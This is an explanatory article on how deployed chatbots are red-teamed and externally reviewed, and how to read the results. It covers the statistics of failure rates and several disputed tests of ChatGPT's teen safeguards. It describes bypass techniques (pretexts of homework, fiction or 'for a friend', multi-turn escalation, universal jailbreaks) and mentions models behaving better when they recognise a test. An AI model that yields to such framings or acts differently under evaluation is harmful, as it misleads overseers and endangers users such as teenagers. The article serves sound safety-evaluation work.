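# Red-Teaming and External Review of Deployed Chatbots, and Why Their Results Are Disputed

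## What red-teaming and external review are

Red-teaming a chatbot means deliberately trying to make it fail to find its weaknesses. External review means assessment by people outside the company that developed the chatbot, who may test the product or examine the developer's evidence. Companies, regulators, campaign groups and academics use both methods on chatbots that the public already uses, and the results are often disputed. In October 2026, for instance, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) rated OpenAI's chatbot an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. OpenAI replied that the testing did not reflect how its safeguards work, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent or limit harm, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or alerting a parent.

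Replies of that kind turn on what exactly the testers tested, and a chatbot has more parts than its users see.

### The layers of a deployed chatbot

The core of a chatbot is the model, a trained network that takes in text and produces more text. In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) distinguish the model from the product, which is an application built on the model for a particular use, and from the system, which is the product together with the monitoring, staff and users around it. A deployed chatbot is the whole thing that people use, including the monitoring.

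A chatbot processes a user's message in several layers. Before the conversation starts, the developer gives the model instructions that set its role and rules, which the user usually can't see. When the message arrives, an input filter may block it. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK's online safety regulator, describes filters that match forbidden keywords and others that use a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. If the message gets through, the model either answers or refuses, because developers train models to recognize and refuse some requests. An output filter may check the reply before the user sees it.

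Account settings change what happens at each of these points. The Youth AI Safety Institute describes ChatGPT for Teens, which has no model of its own, as "a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers, and interface features". OpenAI applies it to accounts that belong, or seem to belong, to users aged 13 to 17. A developer can also monitor many conversations for patterns and then ban an account, notify a parent or fix a weakness. A tester who studies a single exchange will not see any of this monitoring or the actions that follow.

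The same prompt can face different safeguards depending on how it is sent. A prompt sent through the API, the interface developers use to access a model, is subject to the model's refusal training but often to none of the app's filters or age settings. A researcher who types it into the app sees the combined result of every layer and usually cannot tell which one acted. Wang and colleagues recommend testing safeguards both together and one at a time, because a strong safeguard can hide a weak one, though only someone who controls the layers can test them separately.

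They also want researchers to prioritize testing products over bare models, arguing that risk depends on use. Material that suits a brainstorming tool for novelists may not suit a math tutor for children. That is a good reason to test products, but testing models is still useful. As they acknowledge in the same paper, an attack that exploits a general principle can work against many products, and testing the underlying model may be the quickest way to find it.

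### Red-teaming, benchmarks and the review of evidence

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI defined red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", and added that it often happens under controlled conditions with the developer's cooperation. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), based on 26 interviews and observation of three public events, found that the work consists mostly of prompting. A tester writes a message intended to get a bad answer, reads the reply, and adapts the next message to it. Software can do the same at larger scale.

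A fixed benchmark gives every model the same predetermined list of prompts, without adapting them, and usually scores the answers automatically. In 2024 the industry group MLCommons released a trial version of a safety benchmark with more than 43,000 prompts in 13 categories of harm. Ofcom observes that a fixed list lets observers compare models but is hard to update. It also notes that a red team can pursue a weakness as soon as it appears, though two exercises are seldom comparable. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel et al., 2024), which draws on Microsoft's work, distinguishes red-teaming from safety benchmarking. Some published tests combine the two. The Youth AI Safety Institute set out to probe for failures, as a red team would, but it ran the same prompts before and after the launch of the teen product, as a benchmark would.

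In a review of the developer's evidence, outsiders read the developer's internal test results, descriptions of safeguards or usage records (logs of real conversations, and statistics from them) and judge whether this material supports the developer's conclusions. Unlike either sort of external testing, the review produces no new answers from the chatbot. It can cover matters that can't be tested by prompting, such as how often monitoring catches a problem, but it depends on what the developer hands over. The results of a spot check, in which someone examines a random sample of live answers for harm, are worth asking for. Ofcom ranks spot checks among the least rigorous methods of evaluation, but they draw on real use, which a red team's prompts do not.

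### Who does the testing

By the time Ofcom wrote about red-teaming in 2024, most large developers had said publicly that they red-team their own models, some once before release and others repeatedly. Their staff can inspect every layer and fix what they find. The developers also have an interest in the outcome because, as Ofcom notes, they want to prove to customers that their models are safe.

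Developers also hire or invite outsiders. OpenAI brought in 50 specialists to test GPT-4 in the six months before its release, each for 10 to 40 hours. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, paid hackers for each weakness they found in its new AI features and gave them an initial list of about a hundred images to try to generate, all of a kind its rules prohibited. Other companies contract the work out. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming practice, contractors' staff described the job as simulating an adversary to detect technical risks. An invited tester may get early access or help from the developer's engineers, but the developer usually decides what the tests cover.

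Uninvited outsiders decide for themselves what to test. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested six popular chatbots on its own initiative. Such groups mostly have the same access as any customer, and they run a risk because their deliberate attempts to provoke forbidden answers can look like abuse of the service. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes that developers open broad programs for reporting flaws and offer legal safe harbors, which protect researchers from legal action. A tester's relationship to the developer affects which questions get asked and how much of the chatbot the tester can see, but it doesn't settle whose results are right.

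### From war games to DEF CON

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a war game adopted by the Prussian army in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, ran simulations for the government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. By the 1980s the National Security Agency was using red teams to test the security of classified systems. Military and security red teams questioned plans and organizations as well as equipment, and Majumdar and colleagues object that AI red teaming has narrowed to a search for flaws in models.

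A large public exercise followed in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people attacked eight models in more than 17,000 conversations, on 21 challenges that ranged from cybersecurity to misinformation. Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024) reported that 2,702 conversations, or 15.5%, succeeded. The organizers caution in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) that some companies had supplied research models with little safety training, while others had put extra safety layers around theirs.

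### One test from start to finish

The steps of red-teaming are easier to follow in a smaller event. On October 25, 2023, the Royal Society (the UK's academy of sciences) and the non-profit Humane Intelligence gathered 40 postgraduate students in health and climate science to test whether a model would help them produce scientific falsehoods. The Royal Society's *Red teaming large language models (LLMs) for resilience to scientific disinformation* describes what they did.

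The organizers began by choosing a harm, misinformation. That category is too broad to test, so they worked with scientists to turn it into specific challenges, such as producing a sales pitch that makes an unproven product seem scientifically supported.

The students then wrote their own prompts, and each played two of four roles: a well-meaning person who spreads errors by accident, a profiteer, an attention-seeker, and an operator running an influence campaign. They got more disinformation out of the model in the three ill-intentioned roles than in the well-meaning one.

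Then a tester has to pick an account and a version. The testers at the Royal Society all used Llama 2, a model from Meta, on a platform that Humane Intelligence had built for such events, so the findings apply to that model and not to any consumer app that runs on it. Someone testing a deployed chatbot has more to record: whether they used the app or the API, whether the account was free or paid, the age on the account, which settings were on, and the date. The Youth AI Safety Institute reports that it confirmed its accounts were in the new teen mode before repeating its prompts.

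The students collected and submitted more than 260 answers in about two hours. The instructions for the sales-pitch challenge told them to submit a conversation once the model had produced the misleading text, so the total is closer to a count of apparent successes than a count of attempts. To calculate a success rate, testers would also need to record the refusals.

After the answers are collected, a judge, who may be a person or another model, decides whether each one counts as a failure. At the Royal Society, staff of the two organizations graded the answers against a simple rubric. If testers make *n* attempts and the judge marks *k* of the answers as failures, the attack success rate is *k*/*n*. Some testers use finer grades, such as the safety company ActiveFence, which has used a five-point scale that separates a proper refusal from a reply that was harmless only because the model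 had not understood the request.

Last, the testers publish their results. The Royal Society published example prompts and answers, along with the limits of the exercise: all the participants lived in the UK, it covered only one model, and the analysis was rapid. Many red teams report only to the developer, so outsiders cannot check any of the earlier steps.

### Four claims a test may support

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of statement about a test in which one attack method succeeds in 65% of attempts and another in 40%. Saying that the first method succeeded more often in this test is a description. Saying that it would succeed more often in general is an inference, and calling it the better method is an evaluation. The inference treats the attack success rate as an estimate of a quantity nobody observes directly,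 the probability that an attack from some wider, stated set would succeed if the scoring were perfect.

Arguments over chatbots mostly involve four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. *The chatbot can do X.* One genuine answer containing X is enough, provided that the tester kept the whole conversation and a record of the version and settings.
2. *The chatbot does X at a certain rate.* The tester needs a sample of conversations that represents a stated population of them, and a judge whose errors are rare or of known size.
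3. *A named safeguard works or fails.* The tester needs to show that the safeguard was active on the account, that the case was one it should have covered, and what it then did.
4. *One version or product is safer than another.* The tester needs the same prompts, comparable settings, an equal number of tries and the same scoring on both sides, and a difference too large to put down to chance.

Readers most often misread the rate in the second claim. An attack success rate is the share of attempts to cause a failure that succeed, while a harm rate is the share of conversations, in a stated population, that contain a harmful answer. A tester cannot calculate one from the other without knowing how often real users write prompts like those in the test.

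Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for the comparison in the fourth claim. First, the quantities that the two numbers are meant to represent must be worth comparing. A medical trial would fail this condition if it compared two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. The researchers find similar mismatches in well-known studies of attacks on models. Second, each number must measure what it is supposed to measure. A test that defined an unsafe answer as one containing the word "hibiscus" would not measure safety, even if it applied the definition without error.

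The DEF CON exercise easily meets the standard for the first claim, since participants got models from leading companies to break their rules thousands of times. Its 15.5% rate comes from a contest in which everyone was trying to win, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary users met rule-breaking answers in 2023. It also can't be used to rank the companies or to tell whether their extra safety layers helped, because the organizers' dataset did not label the conversations by vendor.

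## What a failure proves and what a clean result proves

If a tester sends a chatbot 520 harmful requests and it complies with one, the tester has shown that the chatbot can fail. If it refuses all 520, the result is clean, meaning the tester observed no failures, but this doesn't show that the chatbot can't fail. Neither result gives the failure rate, but simple probability is enough to work out which rates each result makes implausible.

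### One failure

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strongly one reported failure supports the claim that a chatbot can fail. Let ε be the chance that a test would report a failure from a chatbot incapable of it, for instance because the judge misread a harmless answer. A reported failure is then up to 1/ε times as likely from a chatbot that can fail as from one that can't. If ε is 1 in 100, it is up to 100 times as likely, and reproducing the failure makes ε smaller. A clean result is almost no evidence that a chatbot can't fail, because one that fails only rarely would probably pass the test too.

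One failure is weak evidence of how often the chatbot fails. By the standard exact method, one failure in 520 independent tries gives a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate of roughly 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 94. If the testers kept trying until something worked and published only the successful attempt, readers can't calculate that range.

A developer who repeats the prompt and gets a refusal has not refuted the finding either. A model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. If a prompt produces a harmful answer 1% of the time, ten new attempts have about a 90% chance of producing none. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found prompts that produced a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more samples. For failures this rare, a full record of the original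 conversation is better evidence than a few attempts to repeat it.

### The limit that a clean result sets

Call *p* the failure rate, the chance that a prompt of the kind in the test produces an answer that the judge scores as a failure. The chance that one prompt produces no failure is 1 − *p*. If the trials are independent, so that the outcome of one gives no information about the next, the chance that *n* prompts produce no failure is

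(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A chatbot with a failure rate of 1% gets through 100 independent prompts without a failure 37% of the time. Its chance of a clean result first drops below 5% at 299 prompts, so testers need at least 299 clean, independent trials before they can state, at the usual 95% confidence level, that the failure rate is below 1%.

That 95% confidence level means that a chatbot with a failure rate of 1% or more would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%, because that chance also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test.

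For rare failures, the formula simplifies to the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/*n* after *n* clean trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and describes its use for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the warning that a risk may exist even when no events have been observed.

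Kaur's calculations show how quickly the demand for trials grows as failures become rarer.

| True failure rate | Chance that 520 prompts give a clean result | Clean trials needed to bring that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

Zero failures in 520 trials gives an upper limit of 0.57% on the failure rate, or about 1 in 174. Critics should not present that figure as an estimate of how often the chatbot fails. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the lower limit in the same calculation is zero, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 1 in 174. Drug safety has the same problem, since the rule of three can overstate the frequency of a side effect that nobody observed.

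### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

Kaur, a researcher at APIsec Research Labs, also asks how much a clean result should shift a person's belief about a chatbot. The method compares two hypotheses. On the first, the chatbot has an elevated failure rate, pᵤ. On the second, it has an acceptable rate, pₛ, which Kaur sets at half of pᵤ because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. A chatbot with the elevated rate passes all *n* trials with probability (1 − pᵤ)ⁿ, and one with the acceptable rate does so with probability (1 − pₛ)ⁿ. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

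[(1 − pᵤ)/(1 − pₛ)]ⁿ

The odds someone should give to elevated risk after the test are their earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the result doesn't help distinguish the two hypotheses. The closer the ratio is to zero, the more the clean result favors the acceptable rate.

Kaur's worked example uses 520 prompts, the size of a public test set called AdvBench. It compares a chatbot with an elevated failure rate of 1% to one with an acceptable rate of 0.5%. The first would pass all 520 prompts about 0.5% of the time and the second about 7.4% of the time, so a clean result is about 14 times as likely from the safer chatbot. After a clean result, someone who had thought the two rates equally probable should give the elevated rate a probability of about 7%.

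Kaur reports the strength of evidence in bits, and each bit doubles or halves the odds. The clean result in this example carries 3.8 bits, so it divides the odds of elevated risk by about 14.

If the elevated rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is 0.05%, the same 520 clean answers provide only 0.4 bits of evidence. A chatbot with the elevated rate would pass 59% of the time, and one with the acceptable rate would pass 77% of the time. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance that the chatbot had the elevated rate should lower that to about 44%, a change that would hardly justify announcing that the chatbot had passed a safety test.

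The number of bits depends on which two rates are compared. In the first example, the "acceptable" chatbot still fails once in every 200 harmful requests. If the acceptable rate were 1 in 10,000 instead, and the elevated rate stayed at 1%, the same clean result would provide about 7.5 bits of evidence. A developer who reports the strength of evidence therefore has to state both rates.

Rearranging the formula gives the number of trials a tester needs. If τ is the target for the likelihood ratio, then

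*n* ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − pᵤ)/(1 − pₛ)]

Cutting the odds of elevated risk to a tenth (τ = 0.1) takes 458 clean trials when the elevated rate is 1%, 4,602 when it is 0.1% and 46,049 when it is 0.01%. Kaur derives the target τ from how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who starts at even odds and considers releasing an unsafe chatbot 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs τ = 0.01, which takes 915 clean trials when the elevated rate is 1% and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

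If testers can run at most 100,000 independent trials, a clean result cannot even halve the odds once the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger, such as help with weapons, is that rare, because nobody has measured those rates well. But if one is, Kaur argues that developers should stop building larger test sets for it and rely on other kinds of evidence.

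### When a clean result and a failure carry equal weight

The same two hypotheses can be used to weigh a test with exactly one failure. In a test of 520 prompts, a single failure and a clean result are equally strong evidence when the elevated rate is about 1.33 in 1,000. The single failure is stronger evidence at lower rates, and the clean result is stronger at higher ones. The rate at which they are equal is inversely proportional to the number of prompts, so for 100,000 prompts it is about 7 in a million.

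| Elevated rate (acceptable rate is half) | Bits from a clean result | Bits from exactly one failure | Hypothesis that one failure favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.78 | 2.77 | Acceptable |
| 1 in 200 | 1.88 | 0.88 | Acceptable |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.38 | 0.63 | Elevated |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.96 | Elevated |

The last column matters when quoting Kaur's finding. At an elevated rate of 1%, a tester should expect about five failures in 520 prompts, and at the acceptable rate between two and three. One failure is below both expected counts, so it favors the acceptable rate, though less strongly than a clean result does. A clean result outweighs a failure that favors elevated risk only when the elevated rate is between about 1.33 and 2.67 in 1,000. A developer could not fairly cite the paper to argue that a clean benchmark cancels out a failure found by critics, particularly if the failure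 is of a rare and serious kind.

### Attacks that work on every chatbot

The calculations so far assume a fixed list of prompts. A skilled red team may succeed in most of its campaigns, where a campaign is one whole effort from a fresh start. Kaur extends the formula to campaigns by replacing the two failure rates with q₁, the chance that a campaign succeeds against a chatbot with elevated risk, and q₀, the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one.

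Skilled red-teaming can be a very efficient way to get evidence. Suppose q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%. One campaign provides 3.17 bits of evidence whichever way it ends, because success is nine times as likely against the riskier chatbot and defeat is nine times as likely against the safer one. If the elevated rate were 0.1%, a fixed test would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence as a single defeated campaign.

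Now suppose the attack succeeds 90% of the time against both kinds of chatbot. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the campaign provides no evidence about which kind the attacker faced. The developer may still need to fix the weakness, but the attack's success is no reason to think the chatbot is worse than its competitors.

An attack success rate reported alone therefore leaves out half of what a reader needs. Kaur recommends measuring q₁ on a positive control, a model already known to have the weakness. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but that almost none report how often their attacks succeed against them. The other rate, q₀, is harder to measure because someone must first establish that a model is acceptable. If the chatbot recognizes tests and behaves better in them, a failed attack is weaker evidence that the model is acceptable than the formula suggests.

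Adaptive attacks also make trials harder to count correctly. If an expert sends 100 messages, each shaped by the last reply, the whole campaign is one trial. Counting each message as an independent trial would make a clean result look far stronger than it is.

### Eight test suites, judged by their size

Kaur applied these calculations to eight widely used test suites. Seven have at least 299 prompts, enough for a clean result to bound one chatbot's failure rate below 1%. None is large enough to bound it below 0.1%. A chatbot that fails once in 1,000 prompts would get a clean result on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, 73% of the time.

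Showing that one version is safer than another takes more data. Kaur calculated each suite's power, the chance that it would detect a real drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. Power was 23% for AdvBench and 19% for the 400 prompts of *HarmBench* (2024). SafetyBench, with 2,100 questions, had the highest power, at 59%. Reaching the conventional 80% would take about 3,679 prompts for each version. Half of the suites had adequate power to detect a drop from 8% to 4%. If a developer reports no significant difference between two versions on a few hundred prompts, the test may have been too small to detect one.

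Kaur took only the number of prompts from each suite and assumed the failure rates, so the audit does not rank the suites. Two of them do not measure harmful answers directly. XSTest's 250 safe prompts measure whether a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Kaur included both because developers cite all eight suites to support similar claims about safety.

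### Are the trials independent?

These figures all assume independent trials, but test sets often contain many versions of the same request. If a chatbot refuses one request for a phishing email, it will probably refuse a reworded one. Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average number of prompts in a group of similar ones and ρ measures how closely outcomes within a group agree. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With groups of 25 and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts give about as much information as 153 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that when outcomes within a group agree perfectly, the whole group counts as a single observation.

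The 520 prompts in Kaur's example come from AdvBench, and many of them repeat each other. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that more than 45% of AdvBench's prompts were nearly identical to others in the set. When less similar prompts also counted as repeats, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of ordinary math problems. *HarmBench* counted just 58 distinct harmful behaviors among the 520 prompts.

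If each of those 58 behaviors counted as only one trial, a clean result would put an upper bound of about 5% on the failure rate, not 0.57%. The evidence in Kaur's 1% example would fall from 3.8 bits to about 0.4. This is a worst case, since different wordings of a request can get different answers and so add some information. But Kaur's claim that AdvBench meets the 299-trial standard holds only if its prompts behave much more independently than their content suggests. Kaur acknowledges that clustering weakens clean results but does not correct the main example for it.

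Developers' own disclosures can also leave the unit of analysis unclear. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported four cases out of 328 prompts in which an answer was scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. Counted per prompt, that gives a 95% range of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of them were harmful. Users receive answers one at a time, so the rate per answer is closer to what they experience, but readers can't calculate it from what was reported. In nine disclosures from leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number of failures and the exact number of trials.

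The usual margin of error is misleading when a test finds no failures. Its formula multiplies the observed failure rate by other quantities, so the margin comes out as zero, as if the test had proved the chatbot perfectly safe. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against such formulas for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points.

### Scoring and resemblance to real use

The measured failure rate also depends on the scoring rule. A stricter judge, who counts borderline answers as failures, will record more failures, and a category of harm that was too rare to test may become testable. If a judge misses half of the failures, 299 trials with no recorded failures limit the true rate to about 2%, not 1%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical researchers who read a report of zero events to ask how thorough the detection was, how many patients were studied, and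 for how long.

A clean result also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur found that AdvBench and HarmBench prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real user queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how close the test prompts are to real attacks. Without another reason to think the test resembles real use, a clean result from even an enormous test sets no limit on the rate of harmful answers in public use.

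### Rare harms and a billion users

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* reports that more than 1 billion people use ChatGPT each week. At that scale, a failure too rare for ordinary tests to detect can still occur many times a day.

Suppose that a billion users each have one conversation a week, that 1 conversation in 1,000 contains a request like those in a test, and that the chatbot fails on 1 such request in 1,000. A test of 520 prompts would have a 59% chance of finding no failures, yet the chatbot would give harmful answers in 1,000 conversations a week. If 1 conversation in 100 contained such a request, that number would rise to 10,000, but the chance of a clean result would still be 59%.

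United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* puts the chatbot's traffic at over 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, when it had just over 700 million weekly users. If one message in a million had received a harmful answer, ChatGPT would have given about 2,500 harmful answers a day. Angell and colleagues give the example of a much smaller service, with a million queries a day and the same risk. It would produce one harmful output a day on average, and at least one on about 63% of days.

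These are counts of answers, not of people hurt. One persistent user may receive many of the answers, and other users may ignore theirs. A thousand mildly offensive jokes a week among a billion users would be a minor problem, but the same number of answers encouraging suicide would be a serious one.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, propose a way to estimate rare failures without running millions of trials. A prompt that gets a refusal may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. They estimate that chance for each prompt, take the ten highest values, and extend the trend to a larger number of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their experiments assume that prompts after release will be of the same kind as those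 in the test, but attackers have good reason to use different ones.

Angell and colleagues use a different method, importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, collect answers from the altered version, and weight each one by how likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 for a given prompt. The samples can be smaller than Kaur's because each answer supplies more information than a pass or a fail. But the method requires access to the model's internals, which someone testing through an app doesn't have, and the researchers found that harmless-looking changes of wording could shift a prompt's risk by several orders of magnitude.

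A developer can also spot-check real conversations. If a reliable judge found no failure in a random sample of about 300,000, the developer could state with 95% confidence that the harm rate was below 1 in 100,000. At a billion conversations a week, that limit would still allow almost 10,000 harmful ones.

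## How the choice of prompts changes the result

A chatbot's failure rate depends on which prompts the testers choose. A critic who wants to know how badly a chatbot can fail will choose different prompts from a developer who wants to know how it treats most users. Both can test the same chatbot honestly on the same day and get very different failure rates.

### How testers choose prompts

In a worst-case search, the tester keeps adapting until some prompt works. A skilled tester usually finds one eventually, so the effort required can be more informative than the success. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long its red-teamers need to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. According to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*,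 that time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. Every system AISI tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass. An attack that takes hours will put off casual users, but the figure doesn't show how many people would try.

Other testers invent a persona and write what that person might send. In late 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN tested ten chatbots using accounts of invented 13-year-old boys. They ran 18 scenarios in which the boy was planning a violent attack, and eight of the ten chatbots would help, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. A persona with a stated age can show whether a chatbot treats a child differently. But adults wrote the messages, and the boys they invented already intended violence, so the results don't show how chatbots respond to 13-year-olds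 in general.

Some failures appear only in long conversations. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training can degrade as a conversation grows. To test for such failures, researchers script a series of messages that leads up to a harmful request. *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026), by the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, used 420 of these multi-step attacks. With a fixed script, every chatbot gets the same messages, but they don't change after an unexpected reply, as a real user's would.

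Testers can also take prompts from real use. In June 2026 AISI released RealityTest, which checks whether AI systems disclose what they are when asked. It bases its questions on how real users ask, in five languages and in text and speech. But realistic wording doesn't show how often people send each kind of message. A random sample of conversations does reflect those frequencies, but it contains few dangerous requests. If 1 conversation in 1,000 includes a dangerous request, a sample of 10,000 will contain about ten.

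### One chatbot with two failure rates

Suppose a chatbot fails on 2% of direct requests for harmful material, 40% of requests made under a pretext such as a school project, and 60% of long conversations that lead up to such a request. Two teams test it with different mixes of the three.

| Kind of test | Failure rate | Share of first team's tests | Share of second team's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
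| Direct request | 2% | 90% | 20% |
| Request with a pretext | 40% | 8% | 40% |
| Long conversation | 60% | 2% | 40% |
| **Overall failure rate** | | **6.2%** | **40.4%** |

Each overall rate is a weighted average. If *w* is the share of tests of one kind and *f* is the failure rate for that kind, then

overall rate = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + *w*₃*f*₃

The first team's result is (0.90 × 2%) + (0.08 × 40%) + (0.02 × 60%), or 6.2%. The second team's result is (0.20 × 2%) + (0.40 × 40%) + (0.40 × 60%), or 40.4%. Both teams tested the same chatbot, and neither made an error.

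A change in the mix can hide an improvement. If the developer halves all three failure rates and the second team tests the new version, it will find an overall rate of 20.2%. Anyone who compares that with the first team's 6.2% for the old version will conclude that the chatbot now fails three times as often. Readers can avoid this error if each team publishes the rate for each kind of test, because they can then apply whatever mix they think is realistic.

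Suppose the first team's mix matches how real users ask for harmful material. Pretexts and long conversations would then make up only a tenth of these requests but account for 71% of the failures. The developer could truthfully tell the second team that the other 90% of requests are direct and that the chatbot handles 98% of those safely. But a developer can't dismiss a test just by showing that few people behave as the testers did, because an uncommon kind of use can cause most of the harm.

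Even with a realistic mix, 6.2% would be the failure rate for harmful requests, not the harm rate for all conversations.

### "Safety Not Found"

In November 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Harm (CCDH), the renamed group that had worked with CNN, published *Safety Not Found*, a test of ChatGPT's protections for teenagers. According to news reports, the test found that ChatGPT's answers were harmful 41% of the time, and 82% of the time once researchers used simple tricks, a figure that is easy to misread.

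*Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, from the commentator Brinsa's newsletter, gives the fullest account of the method. The researchers set up four free ChatGPT accounts, one each for the US, the UK, Ireland and Canada, and registered every user as 13 years old. They linked each account to a parent's account and waited at least a day. Between October 13 and 16, they asked each account the same 30 questions, each in a new conversation. The questions were deliberately hard, with ten on eating disorders, ten on substance abuse, and ten on suicide and self-harm.

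The researchers judged 49 of the 120 first answers (41%) harmful. They counted an answer as harmful if it contained information that could enable the behavior, even if it also included a warning or a crisis line. Half of the first answers about eating disorders were harmful, compared with 36% on the other two subjects combined.

They then returned to the 71 questions that had received safe answers and spent up to 20 more minutes on each, often saying that the request was for homework, research or fiction. This produced harmful answers to another 49 questions, for a total of 98 out of 120, or 82%. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) reports that one of these requests, presented as a fiction exercise for homework, succeeded in 57 seconds.

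The 82% is therefore a cumulative figure, and half of the failures in it happened before anyone tried a bypass. CCDH said in a social media post, quoted by Tech Times UK, that ChatGPT gave dangerous advice "82% of the time with simple bypasses", but the follow-up attempts succeeded on 49 of 71 questions, or 69%. The 69% is a rate per question, and a researcher could send many messages in 20 minutes, so the share of individual messages that got a harmful answer may be much lower. When OpenAI paused the Irish account partway through, the researchers counted its unfinished attempts as safe, which pushed the figure down.

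The effective sample is also smaller than 120 answers, because every account received the same 30 questions. If the 120 first answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval around 41% would run from about 32% to 50%. If a question always got the same kind of answer in all four countries, the test would hold only 30 independent observations, and the interval would run from about 25% to 58%. The right width is somewhere between the two. Both intervals apply only to questions like CCDH's, not to the questions teenagers usually ask.

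OpenAI replied that it was reviewing the findings and that the method isn't applied consistently across AI products. The objection about consistency doesn't affect the finding that ChatGPT gave harmful answers to accounts registered to 13-year-olds, often without any pretext. It would be a good objection to a claim that ChatGPT is less safe than its competitors, because CCDH didn't test any competitors in this study.

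CCDH argued that the stakes are too high for safeguards "to fail even once", according to a summary in Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). By that standard, a chatbot would fail after a single harmful answer, whatever the percentage. No chatbot is likely to meet it, given that AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. The 41% is more useful to a reader who accepts that some failures are unavoidable, because a developer can reduce a failure rate of two in five on plain questions.

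The test also covered OpenAI's promise to alert parents when a teenager may be in danger. The Irish parent's account received two alerts, the UK one received one, and the American and Canadian ones received none. All three alerts concerned suicide and self-harm. According to Brinsa, OpenAI's system checks for signs that a teenager might hurt themselves, including signs of disordered eating, and trained reviewers then decide whether to contact the parent. The lack of alerts about eating disorders is therefore relevant to the promise, but substance abuse may fall outside it. The choice of prompts makes both gaps harder to interpret, because thirty questions in separate conversations may look less like a child in distress than one long conversation would, and only OpenAI knows which of the thirty reached a reviewer.

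### The objection that the prompts were contrived

Developers often object that nobody uses the product the way the testers did, and testers reply that real users do. In its 2025 study *Fake Friend*, CCDH found that it could get past refusals by saying that a request was "for a friend" or "for a presentation", which takes no expertise.

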